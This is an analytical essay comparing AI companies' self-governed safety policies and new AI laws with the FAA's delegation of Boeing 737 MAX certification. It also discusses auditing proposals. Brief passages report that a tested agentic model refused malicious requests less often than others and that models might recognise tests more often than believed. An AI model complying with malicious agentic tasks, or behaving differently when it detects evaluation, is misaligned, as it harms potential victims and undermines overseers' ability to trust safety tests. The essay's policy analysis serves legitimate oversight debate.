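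Some of Anthropic's safeguards go beyond what its RSP requires, since the RSP has no threshold for hacking. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and plans to give verified professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks for now, while it works to reduce how many harmless requests its classifiers block.

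The system card also reports unfavourable results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The test excluded the additional safeguards that protect the released product. Such a result does not block release under the RSP's thresholds, so its importance depended on how much confidence Anthropic had in those safeguards.

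Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, approves decisions to release models. Anthropic publishes its broader case for continuing to develop and deploy models in a Risk Report every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether that assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the trustees. The board and the trustees must give explicit approval only if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

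Opus 5.5 came out between two of these reports. Its system card concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low, and cites the previous month's report in support. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the argument in eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its account of the possible threats is sufficient. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

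An assessment written before the final product existed was central to the MCAS failure. To prevent this, Anthropic's rules require it to publish a new analysis when it releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also ran new tests of Opus 5.5's behaviour. The weakness of the rule is that Anthropic makes this determination itself and, like Boeing, has a reason to leave an earlier assessment unchanged.

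The RSP provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The inspector general's audit of the MAX suggests how limited such a check can be, because the auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the plane.

The public sees more of the reasoning in AI than it did in aviation. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and anyone can read it on the day of release. Only Boeing and the FAA could read Boeing's system safety assessment. But outside readers of a system card cannot demand the underlying data or delay the release, as an FAA engineer could.

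### Rewriting the standard

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first RSP (September 2023) defined levels of capability and the protections required at each. Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The second version (October 2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

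Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. The current version commits it to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve models that have crossed the AI research threshold:

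- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

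Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably when the pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

Its argument for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument has some force when competitors are not required to pause too. It would have much less force in aviation. Boeing feared falling behind Airbus, but Airbus must also meet the FAA's rules before US airlines can fly its aircraft.

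However, the same argument could justify weakening almost any commitment, and the company making it has a commercial interest in continuing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle, though he still expected the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

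Anthropic has frequently made smaller revisions. In 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had allowed better tests and that the longer interval would avoid rushed ones. In 2026 it revised the AI research threshold in April and July and the threshold for novel weapons in May. Some of the changes added scrutiny. Since April, the trustees have been able to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

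Anthropic publishes each version of its safety policy with a list of changes, which the board must approve after consulting the trustees. People outside the company can see the revisions but have no say in them. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, cannot revise the certification basis for its own design. It can ask for an exemption or for permission to use an older edition of a rule, but the FAA decides.

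OpenAI works in a similar way. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision. A board committee can overrule the leadership.

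OpenAI's standards, like Anthropic's, depend in part on what rivals do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### What the law adds

Lawmakers have largely built on these company policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws leave the first assessment to the developer, and none requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release. The table compares the three laws with aircraft certification and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

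| Rule | Who assesses | Who checks | Before or after release | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft certification | The manufacturer shows compliance | The FAA, or the company's unit acting for it, makes the finding | Before | No certificate, so no passenger flights |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer | The European Commission's AI Office | The developer assesses before release and the office can step in afterwards | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible restriction or withdrawal of the model |
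| California SB 53 | The developer | The state's attorney general | The developer publishes a report by the time of release and enforcement follows | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Mostly after | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | The developer | An outside auditor and a committee of the developer's board | No government approval before release | None in law |

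The EU's rules are the most demanding of these. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this category.

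A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework, uses it to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The model can go on sale without the office's agreement, but the office can request information, evaluate the model itself and require changes. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the delay reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) applies to high-risk AI systems, which come under a separate part of the law.

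California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

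SB 53 therefore lets the state enforce a company's own policy. If a developer promises a test and skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the developer still decides what to promise, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The enforceable document may also differ from the developer's best-known policy. Anthropic meets its obligations in California and the EU through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and it continues to describe the RSP as voluntary.

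New York's law mostly follows California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit could reveal that a developer's methods are poor, but it would come too late for many individual release decisions. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within three weeks of each other.

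Two California bills from 2025 addressed who might do such checking. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models receive some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813 came closer to delegation than SB 53 does, because the certifiers would have drawn their authority from the state. But certification would have been voluntary, and the certifiers would have been outside organisations, unlike the Boeing employees who act for the FAA.

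At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies may well keep to the accord, particularly while the president takes an interest, but it gives the government no legal means of compelling them to.

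### Why this is not delegation

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers' policies with the certification of the MAX. They write that the companies have "defined, conducted, and enforced" the policies that are supposed to constrain their own decisions, and they call this the same self-certification dynamic that congressional investigators identified at Boeing. In both cases, people who judge a product's safety work for the company that wants to sell it, but the two arrangements differ legally.

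A regulator can delegate only a power it has. US law gives the FAA the power to decide whether a design complies, and a member of Boeing's unit who finds that a design complies is using part of that power, which the FAA can take back.

No US law requires a safety finding before Anthropic releases a model. When the company concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold, it was deciding what to sell, as any business may, subject to general business law and newer disclosure duties. Its Responsible Scaling Officer acts only for Anthropic. A regulator that disagreed could not take back the decision, because it never delegated the authority to make it. The regulator would need a separate legal power to intervene, such as the one the AI Act gives the European Commission, and would normally use it after the release.

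Boeing had to apply to the FAA and submit its plans, and the agency was entitled to ask about MCAS, which Boeing failed to describe fully. Outsiders who want to examine an AI model before release usually need the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers typically grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

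The comparison with Boeing can understate how much freedom AI developers have. The MAX went through a system in which the regulator had authority over the design, though it used that authority poorly. Anthropic would like AI to have something closer to that system. In its RSP, it writes that the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Before a legislature could let developers' employees make such decisions, as the FAA does with manufacturers' employees, it would have to require an approval that the regulator could delegate.

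## The view that manufacturers should not certify their own products

Critics of delegation argue that if a legislature created a certification for AI like the one for aircraft, it should not let developers' employees grant it. A manufacturer makes money by selling its product, while the public suffers most of the harm if the product is unsafe. On this view, the company can gather the safety evidence, but someone with no stake in the sale must decide whether it is good enough.

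A manufacturer's certification of its own product can be biased even if nobody lies. Certifying the MAX took many judgements on which honest engineers could disagree, such as how severe a failure would be and how quickly a pilot would react. If everyone making those judgements works for a company that needs the aircraft approved, they will tend to decide doubtful cases in its favour. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing the agency's staff wrote in a report that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company with so much money at stake will always make the right findings. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later quoted the report. The incentive the unions described was real, though they had their own interest in keeping work inside the FAA.

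The regulator's supervision is supposed to correct this bias, but critics argue that delegation gradually weakens the regulator's ability to supervise. FAA engineers who no longer do the detailed work learn less about each new design and become less able to question the company's conclusions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suspected that this had happened on the MAX, where FAA engineers may have been too little involved to assess whether the design complied.

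The agency also finds it harder to take the work back. The FAA wrote that US aircraft production and repair would be "unacceptably delayed" without ODAs in its reply to *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit of the ODA programme by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The FAA can legally withdraw a large manufacturer's delegation, but the manufacturer knows how much disruption that would cause.

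### What the House investigation found

The House committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating the MAX and published their report in September 2020. They grouped their findings under five themes: commercial pressure on Boeing, faulty assumptions about MCAS and pilots, concealment of information, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's managers.

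The critics have detailed evidence of commercial pressure at Boeing. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing, which checks that changes to the aircraft's electronics have not broken anything that used to work, to save money. The next year, managers rejected an engineer's request for a second, computer-generated measure of airspeed because of its cost and because it might have required simulator training for pilots. Boeing later gave the MAX's chief project engineer stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Many companies do such things, which helps the critics' case because they object to an ordinary incentive and do not need to show that Boeing was unusually reckless.

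The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which Boeing's unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests:

- In 2013 a unit member agreed to Boeing's plan to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.
- In 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating, and a unit member questioned whether other pilots could counteract it. Boeing decided that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.
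- Several unit members knew about the simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS.
- In 2017 a unit member knew that the alert for a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing went on delivering them, although the approved design included a working alert.

The staff found no evidence that any of these unit members told the FAA, but acknowledged that not every case broke the rules, because the FAA did not generally require unit members to pass on such concerns.

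The cases do not all support the same remedy. The unit member in the 2016 case raised the problem, and another asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Their colleagues dismissed the concerns or explained them away, and the FAA never heard about them. In those cases, requiring unit members to report safety concerns directly to the agency might have been enough, without ending delegation. The 2013 case is better evidence for the critics, because someone who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed to a description designed to reduce the FAA's scrutiny.

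The structure of the ODA made it less likely that concerns would reach the FAA. Individual designees had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the ODA, Boeing's managers and advisers stood between unit members and FAA specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. This saved the FAA time, but it also let Boeing settle questions before the FAA knew they had been raised.

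Earlier FAA enforcement investigations had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the people in the top two positions in its ODA "will not advocate" for the company.

### When FAA managers overruled their engineers

The House staff also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing after FAA specialists had judged a design potentially unsafe and in breach of the regulations. One case involved the MAX's rudder cables, and another involved lightning protection on the 787.

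The FAA's own engineers had examined the designs in these cases and objected, so delegation does not directly explain what happened. A ban on self-certification would have left the final decision with the same FAA managers. The cases do support the broader claim that an agency can become too attentive to the company it regulates. Anyone who wants to return all certification to the FAA has to explain how the agency would resist pressure from manufacturers.

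A survey of the FAA's safety staff, conducted between October 2019 and February 2020, suggests that the problem went beyond two disputes. Among respondents in the Aircraft Certification Service, 56% thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". However, only about a quarter of the 7,147 people invited took part, and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to answer. Even so, 69% of all respondents felt comfortable reporting safety concerns.

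The investigation is also limited because it examined only Boeing's ODA, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged. The investigation therefore cannot separate the effects of delegation from those of Boeing's management. If other companies' unit members routinely brought bad news to the FAA under the same rules, the fault would lie more with Boeing than with the system.

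The staff called the conflict of interest "inherent", but they did not conclude that Congress should abolish delegation. They wanted a stronger FAA oversight structure and a better certification process. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, saw the report as a roadmap for increasing federal oversight. People who cite the report against all delegation go further than the staff did.

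### The inspector general's warnings

In one of his warnings, issued in November 2011, the inspector general said that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules under the ODA programme, and that some offices were not effectively tracking or dealing with unit members who performed poorly. The programme had also greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who worked on the agency's behalf. The House staff date this warning to 2012, probably because it appeared in a report on the Transportation Department's main challenges for the 2012 fiscal year.

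The 2015 audit, by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examined six companies with ODAs, including Boeing, and the FAA teams that oversaw them. Of the 159 inspectors and engineers on those teams, 70 (44%) did not complete the minimum number of inspections in fiscal 2014. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing personnel who did work for the FAA, and reviewed 9 of them that year. The auditors' statistician thought almost 60 would have been an appropriate sample.

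The teams also spent much of their effort on trivial matters. About half of the 123 findings from the FAA's audits of five companies, conducted every two years, concerned minor issues such as paperwork errors. One finding was that a company had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. The FAA and a company took more than a year to resolve another finding, about informal notes in a project folder. Meanwhile, four companies' own audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and FAA offices varied in how thoroughly they reviewed such audits.

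The best-known number from the 2015 report is that the FAA oversaw only 4% of the personnel doing delegated work. The auditors were counting a much smaller group than this suggests. Five of the six companies had unit members stationed at their suppliers, 411 people in all, and the FAA reviewed 16 of them in fiscal 2014:

16/411 = 3.9%

All 16 belonged to one company and worked in the United States, although 101 of the 411 were abroad. The figure excludes everyone at the manufacturers' own sites, so it does not measure how closely the FAA supervised the engineers who approved designs such as MCAS. It does show a serious gap in production oversight. At one fuselage supplier, for example, the FAA conducted no ODA-related oversight of the unit members that year.

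The inspector general still considered delegation "an essential part" of meeting the FAA's certification goals. He wanted the agency to spend less time on individual projects and employees, and more on whether a company's whole system worked, so that FAA staff could concentrate on the riskiest designs. The FAA's unions, however, objected in their 2017 report to a planned 60% cut in FAA engineers' involvement in certification oversight and to a greater reliance on audits after approval. They thought such audits were unlikely to find a dangerous feature and would happen when the aircraft was already carrying passengers.

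The MAX record gives some support to both. The FAA engineer who reviewed the MCAS safety assessment was examining an individual project, but he still missed the extension of MCAS to low speeds because his version of the assessment was out of date. An audit of Boeing's system for updating assessments might have exposed the problem, but only if the FAA had done it before approving the aircraft.

The FAA has been slow to improve how it chooses what to inspect. In 2024 the inspector general again found that the agency was not using data to target its audits of Boeing, AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported. The inspector general's audit, however, covered production of the 737 and 787, not design certification.

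### Did Boeing certify 96% of its own work?

Critics of delegation often say that Boeing "self-certified 96%" of its work. Official figures of about that size exist, but they count different things. One came from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General in 2015. The others come from that office's 2020 timeline of the MAX, which House staff cited for both a 2018 industry figure and the growth of delegation on the MAX.

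| Share | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Design decisions that one unnamed manufacturer approved for all its own aircraft | Published in 2015 |
| About 94% | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft | 2018 |
| 32% | The MAX's certification plans delegated to Boeing's unit | 2013 |
| 87% | The same | November 2016 |

The 96% claim is closest to the figure in the second row. It may come from similar FAA data for Boeing alone, but it does not match any published count for the MAX. Anyone who cites it as the share of the MAX that Boeing approved is probably confusing the company's total certification activity with a single project.

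Even an accurate percentage of delegated activities would be weak evidence about safety, because it gives a seat fitting the same weight as a flight control system. The ODA programme was meant to leave low-risk items to companies, so a company would approve most items even if the programme worked as intended. The more damaging fact about the MAX is that the delegated items included the safety documents for MCAS.

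### A market for private regulators

Some writers on AI have taken the MAX as a reason to give safety decisions to people outside both the company and the government. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) presents the crashes and the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as cases that show the limits of hybrid regulation, in which public and private bodies share the work. That term fits the MAX better than "self-regulation", which the paper uses for arrangements that lack formal public accountability, because Boeing was subject to the FAA's rules and supervision throughout.

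Clark and Hadfield propose a regulatory market. A government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, and would license and supervise private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving the government's outcomes, and the government would watch for collusion or lax standards. Clark and Hadfield work through an example involving commercial drones, whose AI models an attacker might try to deceive.

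They prefer this to direct government regulation because they doubt that public agencies can afford the necessary expertise or move quickly enough. They note that the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. The comparison is loose, because neither sum was only for AI and the foundation is not a regulator. But the FAA's difficulty staffing its Boeing office suggests the concern is reasonable even in a field with a long-established regulator.

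A regulatory market would change who employs the people judging compliance. The FAA already set the standards for the MAX, as a government would in Clark and Hadfield's scheme, but the unit members who applied them worked for Boeing. A private regulator would be a separate organisation with other clients and no aircraft or AI model of its own to sell.

Credit ratings show why separating certifiers from manufacturers may not be enough. The rating agencies were independent companies, but the issuers of the securities they rated usually paid them and could take their business elsewhere. Clark and Hadfield recognise the danger of capture and argue that governments can reduce it through market design. They find more encouraging precedents in the private bodies that certify medical devices and in the approved regulators of legal services in the United Kingdom.

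### Independent audits of AI developers

Brundage and colleagues make a related argument, based on the poor record of companies in many industries that check their own work. They think publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details of AI systems are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see those details, test the developer's claims and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Some of the group work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR, and could expect more work if independent audits became more common.

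Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the authors define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to trust the developer's statements. The auditor can also draw broader conclusions about risks across the company.
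- **AAL-3** would rest on fewer untested assumptions and a fuller examination of the company's systems and internal processes. It would give more confidence than AAL-2, but would not exclude serious deception.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception by the developer large enough to matter to the conclusions.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

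The levels help explain what an independent auditor could have achieved on the MAX, where access would have mattered at least as much as who paid the auditor's salary. An outside auditor who relied on Boeing's certification documents would probably have missed the extension of MCAS to low speed, as the FAA's reviewer did. One who could interview engineers and read internal records might have found the 10-second simulator test or the unit members' questions about repeated activation.

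Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions remain valid, and the conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Under such a rule, the safety assessment of MCAS would have expired when Boeing gave the software more power over the stabiliser. The rule could be even more useful in AI, where a developer may change a model or its safeguards within weeks of an audit.

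Their proposal gives auditors less power than the strict form of the critics' argument requires. A bad audit report might deter customers and insurers, or lose the developer a government contract, but it would not by itself stop a release. The developer would still make that decision, though the people watching would be better informed. Clark and Hadfield's scheme is closer to certification, because companies could not opt out of having a regulator.

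### Who pays the auditor

The main objection to both proposals is that an auditor paid by the company it audits also has a conflict of interest. It may lose a client if it is too strict, much as a Boeing employee may fear for their career. The objection is particularly serious in frontier AI, which has so few developers that losing one as a client could cost an auditor much of its income.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the danger is real. They would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and standardise the terms of their contracts, so that developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between an auditor and a developer would face a cooling-off period. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. It could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did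 poor work, and the government would approve its standards.

These measures would make an auditor more independent than a Boeing unit member, who is employed by the company under review. An auditor that lost a contract for being strict could keep its other clients, while being lenient would put its right to audit at risk. But that penalty depends on an overseer noticing bad audits, and the FAA's record with its own unit members shows that an overseer can easily spend its time on paperwork instead.

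Breaking the financial link between developers and their auditors would address the conflict more directly. For example, a public body could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they do not make their proposal conditional on finding such a model.

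## The view that delegation works when the regulator supervises it

Defenders of delegation can accept nearly everything investigators found about the MAX. In their view, Boeing described MCAS poorly and the FAA paid too little attention, but a sound system can still produce a bad result when the people running it neglect their jobs. They argue that the engineers who design an aircraft understand it best, so a regulator should use those engineers' knowledge, keep the riskiest decisions for its own staff and supervise the rest.

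### Why use the manufacturer's engineers

The Special Committee argued in January 2020 that FAA engineers, who often come from industry, can lose touch with the latest techniques the longer they work for a regulator, while members of a company's unit use those techniques every day. Unit members need eight years of increasingly responsible engineering experience, and the person who runs the unit needs at least five years of work with the FAA on similar projects. The committee therefore rejected the term "self-certification". It thought delegation under strict supervision increased the number of qualified people checking a design.

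The FAA's workload strengthens the argument. From 2013 to 2017 the agency issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs, 10,340 approvals to manufacture parts, and 1,809 directives to correct unsafe conditions. Few of the approvals can have involved anything as dangerous as MCAS. If government engineers had to make every finding themselves, they would have less time for the few where a mistake could bring down an aircraft, so delegation might make flying safer as well as cheaper to regulate. But this works only if the FAA spends the time it saves on the most dangerous items. With MCAS it did the opposite, first keeping responsibility for the safety documents and then delegating them to Boeing's unit.

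Regulators may also have little choice but to delegate. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) expected some form of delegation to become increasingly necessary, because aviation authorities everywhere are finding it harder to hire and keep leading technologists. Most of the world's authorities already delegate, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. That does not prove delegation is safe, but anyone who wants to abolish it has to explain how a regulator would certify a modern airliner without it.

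Congress had already debated delegation in 1973, when Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The FAA's administrator answered that the government needed private expertise to run its certification programmes. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said that the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the concept. The system stayed as it was. Blaming the execution rather than the concept may have been right both in 1973 and after the MAX, but supporters of delegation can use that defence to excuse any failure unless they say what result would count against the concept.

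### The safety record

At a House hearing after the second crash, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the Transportation Committee, said that the US safety record "absolutely speaks for itself", according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP lawmakers warn against ‘jumping to conclusions’ on 737 MAX crashes*. The Special Committee supplied the numbers. Among US air carriers, deaths per 100 million passengers boarded fell from 80.9 in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in fiscal 2019:

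80.9 / 0.6 ≈ 135

The rate therefore fell by a factor of about 135, but the choice of years exaggerates the improvement because fiscal 1996 included the ValuJet crash in Florida and the loss of TWA flight 800 off Long Island, which together killed 340 people.

The final year is more misleading. Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal 2019, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019, but neither affects the rate because it covers only US carriers and the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. The committee put US traffic at about 1 billion passengers a year, so a rate of 0.6 deaths per 100 million implies about six deaths, while the two crashes killed 346 people. A rate for US carriers mostly reflects how well they fly and maintain their aircraft, but the FAA also certifies designs used by foreign airlines, whose pilots and maintenance it does not supervise.

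The worldwide record is also good. Hart's letter presenting the Joint Authorities Technical Review's work gave a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But such figures cannot show how much delegation contributed. The Special Committee itself credited improvements in technology, training, procedures and oversight. Delegation also changed over the period. Boeing did not move to an ODA until 2009, and for much of the time its individual designees dealt directly with the FAA.

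The committee made a similar argument about MCAS, which it described as a new function in a flight control system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. Those hours were good evidence that the old system was safe, but Boeing had changed the system by adding MCAS.

A good record can also hide a serious fault. After the crashes, analysts searched US flight data for early signs of trouble and found no incidents of runaway trim on the MAX 8. The record is evidence against the critics' broadest claim, that delegation routinely produces dangerous aircraft, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the FAA would catch one bad design.

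### What the two expert reviews concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the FAA is properly involved and supervises the work. The panel found that the FAA had not met this condition for MCAS. The statement includes no measure of adequate involvement, and if a crash is the only sign that involvement was inadequate, the statement is true by definition.

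The panel recommended that the FAA be directly involved in safety-critical areas, either by keeping approvals for itself or by overseeing the work as it happens. It also recommended that the FAA set objective criteria for when its staff get involved, and apply them again whenever a design changes. Under such a rule, FAA engineers might have returned to MCAS when Boeing extended it to low speed.

Hart wrote in his letter that the recommendations do not address whether the ODA concept is desirable in general, so neither its defenders nor its critics can claim that the panel took their side. He told the Senate that the panel also did not measure whether its members agreed. Most of the authorities represented on the panel certify aviation products themselves. Their specialists knew the subject well but were unlikely to question a practice that most regulators share.

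The Special Committee called delegation appropriate and effective, recommended that the FAA keep using it, and warned that dismantling the system could endanger the safety gains of recent decades. It proposed more modest changes. Manufacturers would have to adopt safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling risks across a company and which the FAA then required only of airlines. The FAA would clarify when its specialists and unit members could talk directly, and would train its staff to oversee whole organisations.

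The committee also found that Boeing and the FAA had made "good faith compliance efforts" on the MAX. That finding is limited, because the committee's task excluded investigating the accidents and evaluating any aircraft, system or software. It could establish whether the FAA had followed its procedures for MCAS, but not whether the software was safe.

The committee stressed that the FAA had delegated the flight control system only after several years of design review. This helps the defenders of delegation, because delegation alone cannot explain why the agency knew so little about MCAS. But it also weakens their claim that supervision is a reliable safeguard, because the FAA's own staff were responsible for the system for years and still did not understand it.

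### The Republican objection

House Republicans preferred the Special Committee's account to the Democrats' investigation. In a statement reprinted in AJOT's *Senators Sam Graves, Garret Graves comment on expert review*, Sam Graves called the committee's report unbiased and said it dispelled the idea that the certification system was broken. Despite the headline, both men sat in the House, where Garret Graves was the senior Republican on the aviation panel.

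When the Democratic staff published their report in September 2020, the two men said the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there", according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020). They added that no nonpartisan review had found the system fundamentally broken or in need of wholesale reform. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans called the report "partisan".

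One party's staff wrote the report, so the objection is a fair warning about how to read it. But the objection does not rebut any particular finding, and the inspector general independently confirmed several of the most important facts about MCAS. The silence of the nonpartisan reviews is also weaker evidence than the two men suggested, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review had not considered whether the ODA concept was sound and the Special Committee's job was not to find fault.

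Before the crashes, Sam Graves had already urged Congress to remove barriers to certification so that US manufacturers would not fall behind the rest of the world (Graves and Nolan, 2017, *Why Congress Needs to Pass Aircraft Certification Reform*). His co-author, Rick Nolan, was a Democrat, so support for faster certification crossed party lines. An earlier position does not make either Graves or the Democratic staff wrong.

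The Republicans' response to the inspector general's timeline is a bigger problem for their own argument. According to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves statement*, they said in July 2020 that the timeline showed the FAA had followed its certification process, relying on assumptions that the agency and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. If everyone followed the process and MCAS was still approved, then the process needed repair, and it is hard to maintain that only the people failed.

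The two parties' positions were closer than they sounded. Peter DeFazio, the Democratic chair, told reporters that he did not plan to "scrap" delegation, and Sam Graves wanted the system improved but not dismantled. Both welcomed the House's passage of a reform bill that November, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *In the Wake of the Boeing 737 MAX Tragedies* (2020).

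### Was Boeing unusual?

If Boeing was the problem, other companies with ODAs should have done better under the same rules. There is little evidence on whether they did. The Democratic staff examined only Boeing, as did a later expert panel, which made 53 recommendations on the company's ODA, safety management and safety culture. The Joint Authorities Technical Review made some comparisons but did not review other ODAs exhaustively.

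It found several ways in which Boeing's arrangements stood out:

- The FAA let Boeing's unit accept certification plans, which it does not seem to do widely, so the unit could approve the method of showing compliance as well as the result.
- Other companies had a single manual containing all the necessary procedures. Boeing's manual referred readers to internal documents, which the panel thought made it needlessly complex.
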